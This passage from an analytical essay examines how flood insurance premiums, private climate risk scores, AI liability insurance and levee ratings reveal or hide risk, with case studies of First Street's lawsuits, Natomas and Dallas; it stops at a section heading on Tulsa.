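Since 2021 FEMA has set its premiums using Risk Rating 2.0, which prices each building separately and accounts for the quality of any levee in front of it. The premium for a house outside the mandatory zone can therefore include the chance of a breach. If the invented town had 2,000 identical houses, its expected damage of $2.6 million a year would come to $1,300 a house, before any running costs. The town's map would be the same if that figure were $100.

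A premium has drawbacks as a public statement of risk. It combines the likelihood of a flood with the damage, so a buyer can't tell frequent minor floods from a rare disaster. People outside the zone where insurance is mandatory may never ask for a quote. And because yearly increases are capped, many existing customers don't yet pay the full price.

Still, the new prices have withstood political opposition better than the map has. Ten Republican attorneys general are suing to overturn them. Louisiana, which leads the case, has 400,000 policies, and its residents' premiums are rising by hundreds or thousands of dollars, though about a fifth of policies nationally are getting cheaper. In late July 2026 the Trump administration asked the judge to dismiss the suit, continuing the Biden administration's defence of the system. It cited a council that Trump had set up to review FEMA. In May the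 council recommended that the agency keep Risk Rating 2.0, although four of its twelve members come from states that are suing.

Chad Berginnis, who runs the Association of State Floodplain Managers and supports the new rates, told Frank that the defence was unsurprising because the president keeps saying that disasters cost the federal government too much. That seems right, since whoever is in office has to cover the losses when premiums are too low, and premiums take effect without towns having to adopt them. Louisiana's complaint about affordability is serious, but Congress could subsidise poorer households and leave the price accurate.

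### Zillow takes down the scores

Private companies also estimate flood risk, without needing a town's agreement. The best known is First Street, which began as a non-profit and published its first major report in 2020. It models flooding, wildfire and other hazards for individual addresses and turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 10. It offers the basic scores free through property websites, which makes it dependent on sites that need the cooperation of estate agents.

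Zillow, one of the largest of these sites, announced in autumn 2024 that it would show the scores on its listings. In November 2025 it replaced them with a link to First Street's own site. The California Regional Multiple Listing Service, a database that brokers use to share listings, had questioned the scores' accuracy, and agents had complained that the scores hurt sales. Zillow told Inman, a property news service, that it was following the "varying" requirements of such databases. But the Californian service said it had made no new rules about climate data, according to Real Estate News' *Why did Zillow remove climate data from its home listings?* (2025).

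The agents were probably right that the scores affect prices, though not by much. The Real Deal's *Zillow drops climate risk scores after industry pushback* (2025) reports that in an experiment by Redfin, a rival site, showing flood ratings lowered the sale price of high-risk homes by roughly 1%. Accurate scores ought to lower the prices of such homes somewhat, so a lost sale isn't evidence that the score was wrong.

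The listing service had a better argument. Its chief executive, Art Carter, said First Street gave a 50% chance of flooding that year to whole neighbourhoods that hadn't flooded for 40 or 50 years. At a constant 50% a year, the chance of a house staying dry for 40 years is about one in a trillion. The danger could have grown recently, but Carter said most of these predictions had stood unchanged for almost five years, and the chance of staying dry for even five years is only about 3%. If he described the predictions accurately, some were almost certainly wrong.

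Most owners who say that their house has never flooded have a much weaker case, because a house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 67% chance of staying dry for 40 years.

### Nebraska and Florida go to court

Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, sued First Street on 27 August 2026 (Nebraska Attorney General, *Attorney General Hilgers Files Lawsuit Against First Street for Harming Nebraska Homeowners*, 2026). The Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), brought under the state's consumer protection and deceptive trade laws, accepts that every model makes errors. It mainly objects that First Street advertises scores as "peer-reviewed" and "accurate and reliable at the property level" without telling buyers how uncertain the scores are. It argues that scientists may have reviewed the methods, but nobody has reviewed the score for a particular house. The state wants an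 injunction, refunds and civil penalties.

Hilgers also argues that First Street profits from alarm, because higher predicted losses create more demand for its products. The company became a for-profit business in 2024, and in June 2026 the analytics firm MSCI agreed to buy it for $120 million. The incentive is real but may be weaker than he suggests, because First Street also sells data to banks and insurers, and a bank that believes an inflated figure may turn away good business. But an insurer might welcome a high figure that helps it justify raising premiums.

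The complaint is weak where it uses FEMA's count of risky properties as the standard for First Street's. In South Sioux City, First Street gives 1,461 properties a "major" or higher flood risk while FEMA puts only 91 in its high-risk zone, but the two counts measure different things. First Street looks 30 years ahead and finds many more risky properties along small streams, so part of the gap may be danger that FEMA's map misses.

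The complaint also accuses First Street of contradicting itself over a house in Omaha, which scores 6 but has only a 74% chance of flooding in 30 years. First Street's rule is that any house with at least a 99% chance scores 6 or more. The rule doesn't stop a house with a lower chance from scoring 6 too, so the Omaha score doesn't break it.

Other points count more heavily against First Street. Its page for South Sioux City lists coastal flooding as a hazard, although the city is about 1,000 miles from the sea. The company generally won't change a score because an owner disputes it. An owner who buys a full report can correct details about the house and get what First Street calls a more accurate estimate, but the public score doesn't change.

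Florida filed its own suit on 23 October. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, who was running for re-election, said that homeowners deserved "facts, not alarmist scores". Kaufman and Roston (2026) report in *Florida AG Sues Climate Modeler First Street Over Home Risk Scores* that MSCI did not respond to a request for comment. First Street doesn't appear to have replied publicly to either suit, and neither court appears to have ruled by early December. After Zillow's decision the previous year, First Street's chief executive, Matthew Eby, said that its models rested on transparent, peer-reviewed science and that anyone could read the methods online. According to USC Dornsife, part of the University of Southern California, he also said that the company's data had proved highly accurate in the Los Angeles wildfires of 2025, but even if that is true, it is little help in judging a flood score.

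### How accurate a score is for one house

Nebraska chose the studies in its complaint to help its case, but they come from several groups and all cast doubt on scores for single houses. In October 2025 the Climate Financial Risk Forum compared 13 companies' estimates, including First Street's. One company could rate a property as highly exposed to flooding while another rated it as not exposed, and the estimates diverged more for dates further in the future. Schubert, Mach and Sanders (2024) found only a 24% chance that First Street's model and a second one would agree on whether a property was at risk.

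Disagreement between models shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. A February 2026 study by Dusseau, Zobel and Schwalm compared models with past claims on federal flood insurance. Three commercial models came within 4% of the historical losses. First Street's estimates were roughly twice as high, and it predicted about 1.4 times as many flooded properties as the claims showed. Past claims are an imperfect test of a model that allows for a changing climate, but Eby himself had called real floods and FEMA's claims data the best check. The study is good evidence that First Street's flood estimates are too high overall, but weaker evidence that the other three models are right about any given house, since overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in a total.

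Outsiders have trouble checking the companies' risk estimates further. In 2024 the non-profit CarbonPlan asked nine companies for a small sample of theirs. First Street replied that its data was available online, but the website's terms appeared to forbid CarbonPlan's intended use. The companies that did share data agreed only modestly on how they ranked individual addresses.

None of this makes FEMA's map a better guide. Bloomberg Law's *Zillow Deleting Home Climate Risk Scores Reveals Limits of Data* (2025) calls such ratings far from perfect but a big improvement on federal maps, which are often out of date. A score of 9 is a good reason to look into a house's flood risk, but it doesn't justify walking away from the sale without checking the height of the ground floor.

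First Street and FEMA also handle objections in opposite ways, and neither works well. FEMA listens to owners, most of whom want their property removed from the flood zone. First Street's refusal to do so protects its scores from that pressure but leaves obvious mistakes in place. It gave a house in Asheville, North Carolina, the worst possible flood score, and the house stayed dry when Hurricane Helene devastated the city in 2024. First Street withdrew the score only after the owners complained and the news covered it, and it admitted that the house was in an area where it knew its model was less reliable. It could have disclosed that beside the score from the start.

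The scores are likely to be especially unreliable behind levees. Schubert and colleagues found that First Street's model tended to overstate flooding where the result depended heavily on assumptions about protective structures. National modellers also often lack good data on levees and floodwalls. Residents behind a levee would do better to start with the Corps' entry for that levee, which is usually based on an inspection.

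## Private insurers as judges of AI risk

A premium is an estimate of risk, and private insurers have a stronger reason than FEMA to get it right, because they can't borrow from the Treasury when they charge too little. An insurer that collects $1 million in premiums and then pays $3 million in claims loses $2 million of its own money. If it charges too much, a rival can take the customer.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, contrast insurers with the 500 or more British firms that sell AI assurance, which have much less money at stake if a system they approve goes wrong. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that insures AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Although the argument helps to sell AIUC's product, it is a good one.

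Nuclear power offers the best precedent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on what the inspectors find. The record of cyber insurance is harder to interpret. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims. Trout takes this as a sign that they had priced large attacks fairly well. But Trout also says that a ratio below 40% suggests overcharging, which would mean that insurers overestimated the risk even in a very bad year. Even a good overall ratio would not show that insurers could tell careful clients from careless ones.

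### What a $50 million policy leaves out

A premium reflects only the losses the insurer would have to pay. Suppose an AI company has a 5% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss and a separate 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. Its policy pays up to $50 million.

| | Chance per year | Loss | Expected harm | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
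| Catastrophe | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million | $50,000 |
| Total | | | $100.5 million | $550,000 |

Before the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be about $550,000, or roughly half of one percent of the expected harm. The premium could also fall while the expected harm rose. If the company halved its ordinary failures but doubled the chance of a catastrophe, the expected payout would fall by 36%, to $350,000, while the expected harm would almost double. Customers would then be wrong to take the lower premium as evidence that the company was safer.

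The limit in the example is realistic. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a maximum of $50 million per client for AIUC and $25 million for Armilla, another specialist. OpenAI has reportedly bought cover of up to $300 million. Even with a $300 million limit, the premium in the example would reflect only 0.8% of the expected harm.

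### Other gaps between price and risk

Insurers have little experience of AI losses on which to base prices. The losses that CSIS lists range from 812 Canadian dollars, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. When the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market in 2025, it acknowledged that most answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data". Waiting for more claims may not help much. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks an agent can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows 64-fold in two years, so a two-year-old claim involves a very different system.

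AI losses could also hit many clients at once, since three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the losses are independent, it will almost never pay more than $250 million. But if every client uses the same model and all fail together, the insurer pays $10 billion in about one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest. It would have to charge much more for that group or turn it away, even though no single client is any riskier.

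Liability insurers ignore harm that nobody has to pay for. Trout gives the example of newsrooms that close because of changes in online advertising and social media, for which no court could identify one responsible party. Contracts can also limit what a developer owes. OpenAI's standard business terms generally cap its liability to a customer at the previous year's fees, so its insurer can ignore much of the damage that customers would suffer. Levine (2025) observes in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that human extinction, the extreme case, would leave nobody to sue.

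An insurer that learned mainly from lawsuits would get a distorted picture even of everyday harm, with too much weight on copyright. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) summarises a study by the research organisation RAND. In one database, 150 of 249 lawsuits over generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) concerned copyright or how developers had trained their models. In another, 599 of 713 incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes.

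Insurers have their own reasons to set prices that don't match the risk. Alarm helps them sell cover and justify higher premiums, while competition for a new market can push prices too low. Trout expects some insurers to accept low premiums to win customers and collect data on losses. Both pressures could operate at the same time, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was stronger because they rarely see the prices, although they can read many of the policy exclusions for AI. In the part of the US market where insurers file their policies with state regulators, RAND found AI exclusions but no standalone AI policies.

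### Exclusions and silence

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurer W.R. Berkley had filed an unusually broad AI exclusion. It applies to alleged as well as actual uses of AI, so a company could lose cover because someone suing it mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. RAND found that the exclusion would also apply to claims against executives who had exaggerated what their company's AI could do.

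In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced narrower exclusions that let insurers remove generative AI from general liability policies for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury. The office's forms appear in more than 80% of US property and casualty policies, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted these exclusions. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to use AI exclusions. By April 2026 state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. In July the office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

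These figures probably overstate how much cover insurers have already withdrawn. AIG, for example, filed an exclusion but says it has no current plans to use it. Most insurers still have policies that neither include nor exclude AI, which the industry calls *silent* cover. Trout and colleagues put over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category as of March 2026. Those insurers charge nothing specifically for AI, but only because they haven't priced the risk.

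### Cover with conditions

A few insurers do price AI risk. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays out when an AI system fails to meet an agreed standard, such as a maximum error rate. The premium is unusually informative because the policy covers a measurable failure in a system the insurer has examined. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover while American ones concentrate on exclusions. *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (CSIS and McGee, 2026) reports that CFC, a British insurer, added AI wording to seven kinds of policy in June 2026 and to its intellectual property policy in September.

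AIUC ties its insurance to AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents. Clients must be certified against it, and outside evaluators test their agents every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* notes that AIUC both certifies and insures agents. This creates a conflict of interest, since a lax standard would attract more customers, but it would also lead to more claims. That is better than having a certifier that loses nothing when a certified system fails. But AIUC's stake in each client is capped at $50 million, so its certificate is better evidence about frequent, moderate failures than about a catastrophe.

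### What a refusal shows

An insurer's refusal to cover an AI system is evidence that the system is dangerous only if insurers refuse dangerous systems more often than safe ones. Suppose one system in five is dangerous, and a general insurer refuses 95% of the dangerous systems and 90% of the safe ones. Its refusal should raise the chance that a system is dangerous only from 20% to about 21%. If a specialist insurer tests each system and refuses 60% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones, its refusal should raise the chance to 60%.

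Berkley's exclusion is of the first kind, since it treats a spelling checker much like an agent that runs a power station. The insurers' think tank, the Geneva Association (2025), assessed generative AI against nine standard tests of insurability. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three outright, including the tests for the largest possible loss and for how much clients know that insurers don't. The first failure is some evidence of danger, but the second shows only that insurers can't tell what they would be covering. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, made a similar point in June 2026 when it said that insurers have to "price uncertainty rather than risk" for models that developers release only to selected users.

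Anthropic's share prospectus mixes the two in the same way. The company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' "capacity or expertise", in the words of EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). This is a weak statement against interest, because companies list such dangers partly so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't warned. The company also disclosed, more concretely, that its insurance did not fully cover the $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

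The legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect worries about insurability to prove exaggerated. Cyber insurance also began with small amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about ordinary losses, but cyber cover took about 20 years to mature. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied that market, found that insurers competed more on price and breadth of cover than on getting clients to improve their security. A large AI insurance market could likewise develop without producing good judgments about any one developer.

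### Making developers buy cover

Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the insurance required for nuclear power. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for certain applications, along with strict liability for some harms, under which victims wouldn't have to prove negligence. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the leading developers strictly liable for catastrophes up to a fixed limit and requiring them to insure against that liability.

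The design of the insurance requirement determines whether the premium would reveal anything about the risk. In the 2025 article, Trout warns against requiring many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and the largest companies would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout would instead require only the few leading developers to buy cover, of $2 billion or more each, for named catastrophes alone, and would not let their own subsidiaries provide it.

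Such a policy would cover only 2% of the $100 billion catastrophe in the example, but its price could still reveal the insurer's estimate of the probability. A catastrophe of that size would use up the whole limit, so the expected payout would be 0.1% of $2 billion, or $2 million a year. The expected payout would double if the probability doubled.

Real prices would be much higher. From conversations with insurers, Trout expects premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars, and doubts that the market would supply much more than $500 million. If insurers aimed to pay out 40% to 60% of premiums, as they normally do, those prices would imply a 2.4% to 6% chance each year of losing the full amount. Insurers may think a catastrophe is that likely, but they may mostly be charging for their own uncertainty. Comparing one insurer's prices for different developers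 would be more useful, provided that the law made the insurer publish them. If it charged one developer 6% and another 10% for identical cover, the gap would be some evidence of their relative risk.

Trout suggests that developers get round the shortage of cover by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It could borrow their engineers and would probably understand the risk better than anyone else. But its owners would also pay the premiums, so they would all want them low. Trout would therefore require the mutual to have a high financial-strength rating, which would make underpricing harder. That should help with losses that the rating agency understands, but the agency would know even less than the mutual about an unprecedented catastrophe.

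### Public money and the price

Trout and colleagues think private insurers could, with difficulty, bear a catastrophe costing in the low tens of billions of dollars. For larger losses, most proposals rely on the government. CSIS favours a layered scheme like the one Congress created for nuclear power in 1957. Each developer would have private cover, the industry would share the next layer of losses, and the government would cover losses beyond that. Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS paper, promotes licensed private verifiers of AI. The paper also recommends such verifiers, but Fathom has no obvious stake in the insurance scheme.

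Suppose private cover pays the first $500 million of the $100 billion catastrophe and the industry pays the next $20 billion. That leaves the government with $79.5 billion, or about four fifths of the expected loss. One benefit of the industry layer is that developers have a reason to watch rivals whose accidents they might have to pay for. But politicians would set the price of the government's layer, which is the largest.

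A government that set premiums would have reasons to keep them low, as Congress has done with FEMA's flood insurance. In March 2026, four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that treat insurance as a way to speed up the adoption of AI and other technologies. CSIS doesn't want to copy China's system, but it also wants insurance to speed up adoption. That aim is legitimate, but it conflicts with using premiums to reveal risk, since a price that reflected a dangerous system's risk might be high enough to stop a company from using it. The US oil spill fund shows how premiums could fail to reveal risk. It draws mainly on a fixed tax per barrel, so careless and careful companies pay the same rate.

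*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) tries to protect the price from this. The government would insure developers and charge each a fee based on a survey of experts, including the developers themselves. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honest answers. It asks people for their own view and a prediction of what others will say, and pays more for answers that turn out more common than the group predicted. The survey might bring out private knowledge that no insurer could get. However, the reward would have to outweigh what developers save through lower fees, and it couldn't correct optimism that they sincerely share. Politicians could still overrule the result. If they want cheaper cover, they should subsidise part of the fee and publish both the full fee and the subsidy.

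## Local levee sponsors and the cities that gain from building

Cities also have reasons to prefer low estimates of risk. A city that allows building on low-lying farmland collects fees and later taxes, while most of the cost of a flood falls on residents, insurers and the federal government. California cities have especially needed this income since Proposition 13, a 1978 ballot measure, cut their tax revenue.

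The local sponsor usually has no say over building permits and mainly needs money for repairs. It benefits most when the Corps gives its levee a good inspection rating but a bad risk rating. If the Corps' inspectors find the levee well kept, the federal government pays 80% to 100% of the cost of repairing flood damage, according to the Congressional Research Service. A bad risk rating strengthens the case for a new federal project.

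### Natomas

Natomas is a deep basin just north of downtown Sacramento, surrounded by 26 miles of levees. Until the 1980s the city's policy was to keep the northern part as farmland. According to the Sacramento County Grand Jury's *North Natomas* (2007), an investigation by a panel of local residents, the push to build came mainly from developers who had bought the Kings basketball team and wanted an arena. In May 1986 the city opened the area to building, under a plan that called for the development to produce surplus tax revenue for other parts of the city.

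After major floods that year, the Corps re-examined Sacramento's defences and found that they fell short of the 100-year standard. It estimated that a 100-year flood would flood the basin with two to more than fifteen feet of water. In 1987 FEMA said it would redraw the map, which would have stopped building. The city asked FEMA to wait five to ten years, but FEMA refused. Sacramento then turned to Congress, which in 1988 barred FEMA from using the new flood levels to regulate building in Natomas until November 1992.

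The city showed some restraint in February 1990, when it adopted a policy that in effect stopped house-building in Natomas until the levees met the standard again. The Corps certified the levees in 1998, after $57 million of improvements. The city then lifted its freeze, and more than 30,000 people moved in.

High water in 2005 exposed new weaknesses in the levees. The Sacramento Area Flood Control Agency, the local body responsible for improving them, commissioned a study. It found in March 2006 that the levees had serious defects and that about 20 of the 26 miles needed work. In July the Corps wrote that it could "no longer support our original position", according to an Associated Press story in Claims Journal. FEMA had relied on that position, but a spokeswoman confirmed that it would not re-evaluate Natomas if Sacramento fixed the levees. The flood agency planned to fix them over five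 years for $370 million.

FEMA's answer rewarded the flood agency for starting repairs, but it would also have left a reassuring map in place while the levees were still weak. Jeffrey Mount, a geologist at the University of California, Davis, asked whether there was "the political will to halt development" in the meantime. The city did not have it, and kept issuing permits even after the state's Department of Water Resources advised it in November to consider limiting construction.

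In 2007 the grand jury called for an immediate halt to building. It warned that a flood could make some streets impassable in less than an hour, and that the city had designated no shelters for people who couldn't get out. It also found that the city gave home buyers little or no current information. FEMA had already withdrawn its approval of the levees that January, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Levee study exposes higher risks*, but a new map was still almost two years away.

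On 15 January 2008 the Corps announced that the levees couldn't withstand even a 30-year flood, one with a 3% chance of happening in any year. If that was right, the chance of such a flood during five years of repairs was about 14%, compared with 5% for a 100-year flood.

The Corps had closely examined only two stretches of levee, and city leaders questioned its findings. Roger Henderson, a Corps engineer, said that the seepage and unstable slopes there were reason enough to refuse certification. He was right, because a breach anywhere in the ring could flood the basin. Estimating the total residual risk would have required a much wider survey.

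FEMA said it would put Natomas in a high-risk zone, where builders would have to raise new houses by as much as 20 feet. The Sacramento Bee's *Levee report shocks city* (2008) reports that the city and the local flood agency reacted differently. The city manager was "totally outraged", and Mayor Heather Fargo wanted an act of Congress to stop FEMA. North Natomas accounted for 47% of development in the city, and 8,200 homes there had been approved but didn't have building permits. Stein Buer, who ran the flood agency, had worked closely with the Corps to understand its results, and his agency said the announcement wouldn't change its plans.

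| Who and when | What it said or did | What this cost the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| City, 1987 | Asked FEMA to delay the new map | Nothing; a delay would have protected growth |
| City, 1990 | Stopped most house-building until the levees met the standard | Eight years of growth in Natomas |
| Corps, 1998 | Certified the levees | Nothing at the time |
| Flood agency, March 2006 | Found serious defects through its own study | Put the area's certification at risk, but helped to justify its repair project |
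| Corps, July 2006 | Withdrew its support for certification | Had to contradict its own finding |
| FEMA, July 2006 | Said it would not re-evaluate if repairs went ahead | Nothing; it postponed a dispute with the city |
| State water department, November 2006 | Advised the city to consider limiting construction | Little; it didn't depend on the city's permits |
| Grand jury, 2007 | Called for an immediate halt to building | Little; it had no stake in building or repairs |
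| Corps, January 2008 | Said the levees couldn't withstand a 30-year flood | The city's anger and more damage to its 1998 verdict |
| City, January 2008 | Questioned the findings and sought an act of Congress | Nothing; it was defending its income |

The Corps' two reversals deserve the most weight, because in each it admitted that it had wrongly reassured 30,000 people. But the reversals also partly served its interest, since after Katrina the Corps had good reason to fear approving another levee that failed. The flood agency's study is nearly as believable, because an agency that only wanted to avoid trouble would not have commissioned it. The study did, however, help the agency's case for repairs.

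The grand jury had the least to gain, and its advice was sound. But it relied on findings from the Corps, the state and the flood agency rather than its own measurements, and it couldn't make the city follow its advice.

The city had a fair complaint, because it had supported the levee repairs and had reopened Natomas only after the Corps certified the levees. Claims Journal quotes Fargo as telling reporters that Sacramento was "the poster child of what to do right in flood protection". But the city didn't need a new FEMA map to stop issuing permits, as it had shown in 1990. In 2008 it let builders go ahead if they got their permits before the map took effect in December. In comments on the levee project that year, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried about the "residual flood risk" to new development and wanted a flood safety plan in operation before the city approved any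 more.

The new map brought what the City of Sacramento's *Natomas Floodplain* calls a "de-facto building moratorium". In at least one case the city still issued permits, to the builder K. Hovnanian Homes. FEMA (2010) reviewed them after the city itself concluded that it had given new permission for single-family houses. Building became possible again in June 2015, when FEMA moved Natomas to an interim zone for places with repairs under way. The new zone still counts as high-risk.

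David DeLuz bought a house in North Natomas in 2001, understanding that the authorities had spent millions of dollars making the area safe. He complained in 2008 that homeowners would be "left holding the bag". He had relied on a certificate from the Corps, and nobody who profited from the sale of new houses had much reason to question it.

### Eleven days in September 2005

California already had a state body, the Reclamation Board, that might have questioned such certificates. It oversaw 1,600 miles of levees, mostly in the Central Valley, where cities approved new houses and separate levee districts had to protect them from flooding. On 16 September 2005, less than three weeks after Katrina, the board approved a policy of reviewing every proposal for urban development in designated flood zones.

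The board planned to urge cities to certify that a levee could withstand a 100-year flood before they approved homes behind it. It could only comment, and a city could ignore its comments by making a legal finding that a project's benefits outweighed the risk. But the comments would have been public, and members hoped they would warn buyers.

On 27 September Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger replaced all six sitting members of the Reclamation Board and filled a vacancy. Betsy Marchand, the board's president, said nobody had told them why. In Ag Alert's *Governor names Emma Suarez to Reclamation Board*, the governor says that California needs better planning and new investment in flood defences, and that each new member shares his commitment to seeing that such work is "not ignored or postponed". His statement gives a reason for wanting a capable board, but not for replacing the old one. According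 to Rosenberg's hostile account, *Schwarzenegger Seemingly Sides With Floods vs. People*, a spokesperson said the replacements had been in process for some time.

Rosenberg sees Schwarzenegger's firing of the flood control board as a favour to builders. He cites a Los Angeles Times analysis that found at least 23% of the $75 million Schwarzenegger had raised since 2002 came from construction, development and real estate. The timing is suspicious, since Vogel (2005), in *Schwarzenegger Fires Flood Control Panel*, noted that the board had recently become more aggressive about slowing development on flood plains.

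The innocent explanation is stronger than it first looks, though. The previous governor, Gray Davis, had appointed or kept on all six members, and they served at the governor's pleasure. The membership list of the Central Valley Flood Protection Board (2026), the Reclamation Board's successor, shows that Davis had also installed six members on a single day, in March 2001, more than two years into his term. Schwarzenegger had been in office for 22 months when he replaced them. His appointees were mostly farmers and engineers, and one had run Sacramento's flood agency.

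He also seems to have cared about levees. On 14 September Schwarzenegger (2005) had written to two members of Congress about the need to improve them, citing the disaster in New Orleans. But stronger levees also suit developers, and a governor could sincerely want the repairs without wanting the old board to ask cities to be more careful about building behind existing levees.

The evidence doesn't settle why Schwarzenegger removed six board members, but any later member could see that they had lost their jobs within two weeks of starting to warn about development. California's legislature dealt with this sensibly. Under the California Code, the board that took over in 2008 has seats reserved for an engineer, a specialist in geology or hydrology and an expert in flood control, and the state Senate must confirm the governor's choices. Members now serve staggered four-year terms. William Edgar,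 one of the six, returned in 2012 as the board's president.

Mount, another of the six, could keep asking awkward questions about Natomas in 2006 because he earned his living at a university. The board's members were unpaid, so they lost no income when they were dismissed, but they did lose the power to put their comments into a city's official record.

### The sponsors' case against the Corps' ratings

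Levee sponsors, like cities, have often objected to warnings, but for different reasons. In 2018, senators took up the sponsors' main complaint when they criticised the Corps for publishing risk grades without repairs or costs. They said it is "difficult to perform effective risk characterization and communication" without identified repairs and their costs and benefits (Congressional Record, 2018). They also noted that a bad grade could affect whether FEMA accredits a levee.

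The 2020 law gave the sponsors part of what they wanted by requiring the Corps to name defects and remedies. Under the U.S. Code, the Corps must consult the sponsor about both, but it must give costs only if the owner of a non-federal levee asks for them. The provision does not require the Corps to withhold a grade until it has a remedy.

In March 2022, 34 levee owners and operators from eleven states wrote to the Army that they saw no sign that the Corps was carrying out the new law. Their letter, *Development of the National Levee Safety Program* (2022), makes several further objections:

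- The Corps counts the people and buildings behind a levee as part of its risk. The same people and buildings were the reason for building it, so a levee that protects more gets a worse grade.
- Most sponsors have no power over land use. They want each agency to go on "staying in our lane", with zoning left to cities and counties.
- Most grades rest on quick screenings that a sponsor can't challenge, yet FEMA already uses the Corps' risk assessments to set insurance premiums.

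Accepting the first objection would mean leaving harm out of risk altogether, but the unfairness behind it is real. A sponsor can keep its levee in perfect order and still get a worse grade because the city next door approved a thousand houses. The Corps could deal with this by publishing the chance of failure and the likely harm separately, which residents would also find more useful than a single grade.

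The owners are right that quick screenings need outside review and a way to correct mistakes. But as with FEMA's maps, sponsors would probably appeal mostly against ratings that were too alarming, so a reviewer would also have to look for ratings that understated the risk.

The letter also shows that levee owners and growth interests can't always be separated. An economic development council signed for twelve districts in Fort Bend County, Texas, and the other signatories included a city and a combined city and county government.

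Their best argument is that a rating misleads people if it comes without a remedy and a cost. Suppose two towns each have a high-risk levee that leaves $5 million a year in expected damage. One levee needs $300,000 of new gates, and the other needs $150 million of new foundations. If the repairs removed all the damage, the gates would pay for themselves in under a month and the foundations in 30 years. Voters deciding whether to raise a tax need to know what repairs their levee needs and how much they would cost, which they can't learn from the rating.

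But a family deciding whether to buy flood insurance this year should make the same choice in both towns. So the Corps should publish a remedy and its cost as soon as it can, but should not delay the rating until they are ready.

### Dallas

Dallas is the sponsors' best evidence. The city maintains its own levees, so it had the interests of both a sponsor and a city. After the levees' "unacceptable" inspection in 2009, the Corps said they probably didn't meet even the 100-year standard. According to KERA News' *Dallas Levees Score High In Corps Reassessment*, the Corps' fuller risk assessment in 2012 put the chance of water overflowing the levees at only 1 in 1,000 a year, and the chance of a failure through erosion about a hundred times lower.

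Councilman Scott Griggs asked why Dallas should then spend as much as $30 million on concrete walls inside the levees to stop such erosion. City officials answered that FEMA required engineers to vouch for the levees, and the engineers recommended the walls. Griggs had a point if only property is counted. Even if a breach destroyed all of the roughly $12 billion of property behind the levees, a 1-in-100,000 annual chance of a breach means an expected loss of $120,000 a year, so $30 million walls would take 250 years to pay for themselves. But this calculation leaves out the danger to the 200,000 people who lived or worked there. It also relies on an estimate that the Corps had just revised enormously, and engineers had found porous sand at the site.

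Dallas was only partly right. The bad rating in the 2009 report came with a useful list of 198 specific defects in maintenance and operation, and the city had fixed them all by 2012 (Frisinger, 2014, *US Army Corps of Engineers team totes new tablet technology*). The doubtful finding concerned the ground under the levees, and it took until 2013 to resolve. A report should state plainly how little evidence supports a preliminary finding like this one.

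In September 2014 the Corps raised its rating of the Dallas Floodway levees to "minimally acceptable", which restored the city's eligibility for federal repair money. In *Dallas Floodway Levee System*, an article for the Corps, Frisinger (2014) explains that some parts might still not comply with Corps rules, but the levees should work as intended in a flood up to their full height. The largest flood in the previous 65 years had reached only about halfway up the levees.

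Mayor Mike Rawlings had already declared the levees safe in 2012, in an interview where he also looked forward to lakes, trails and a highway between them. The danger was much lower than Dallas had feared in 2009, but calling the levees "safe" left out the remaining risk. Even a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of an overflow that destroyed half the property behind them would mean $6 million a year in expected damage.

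### Tulsa asks for a worse reputation

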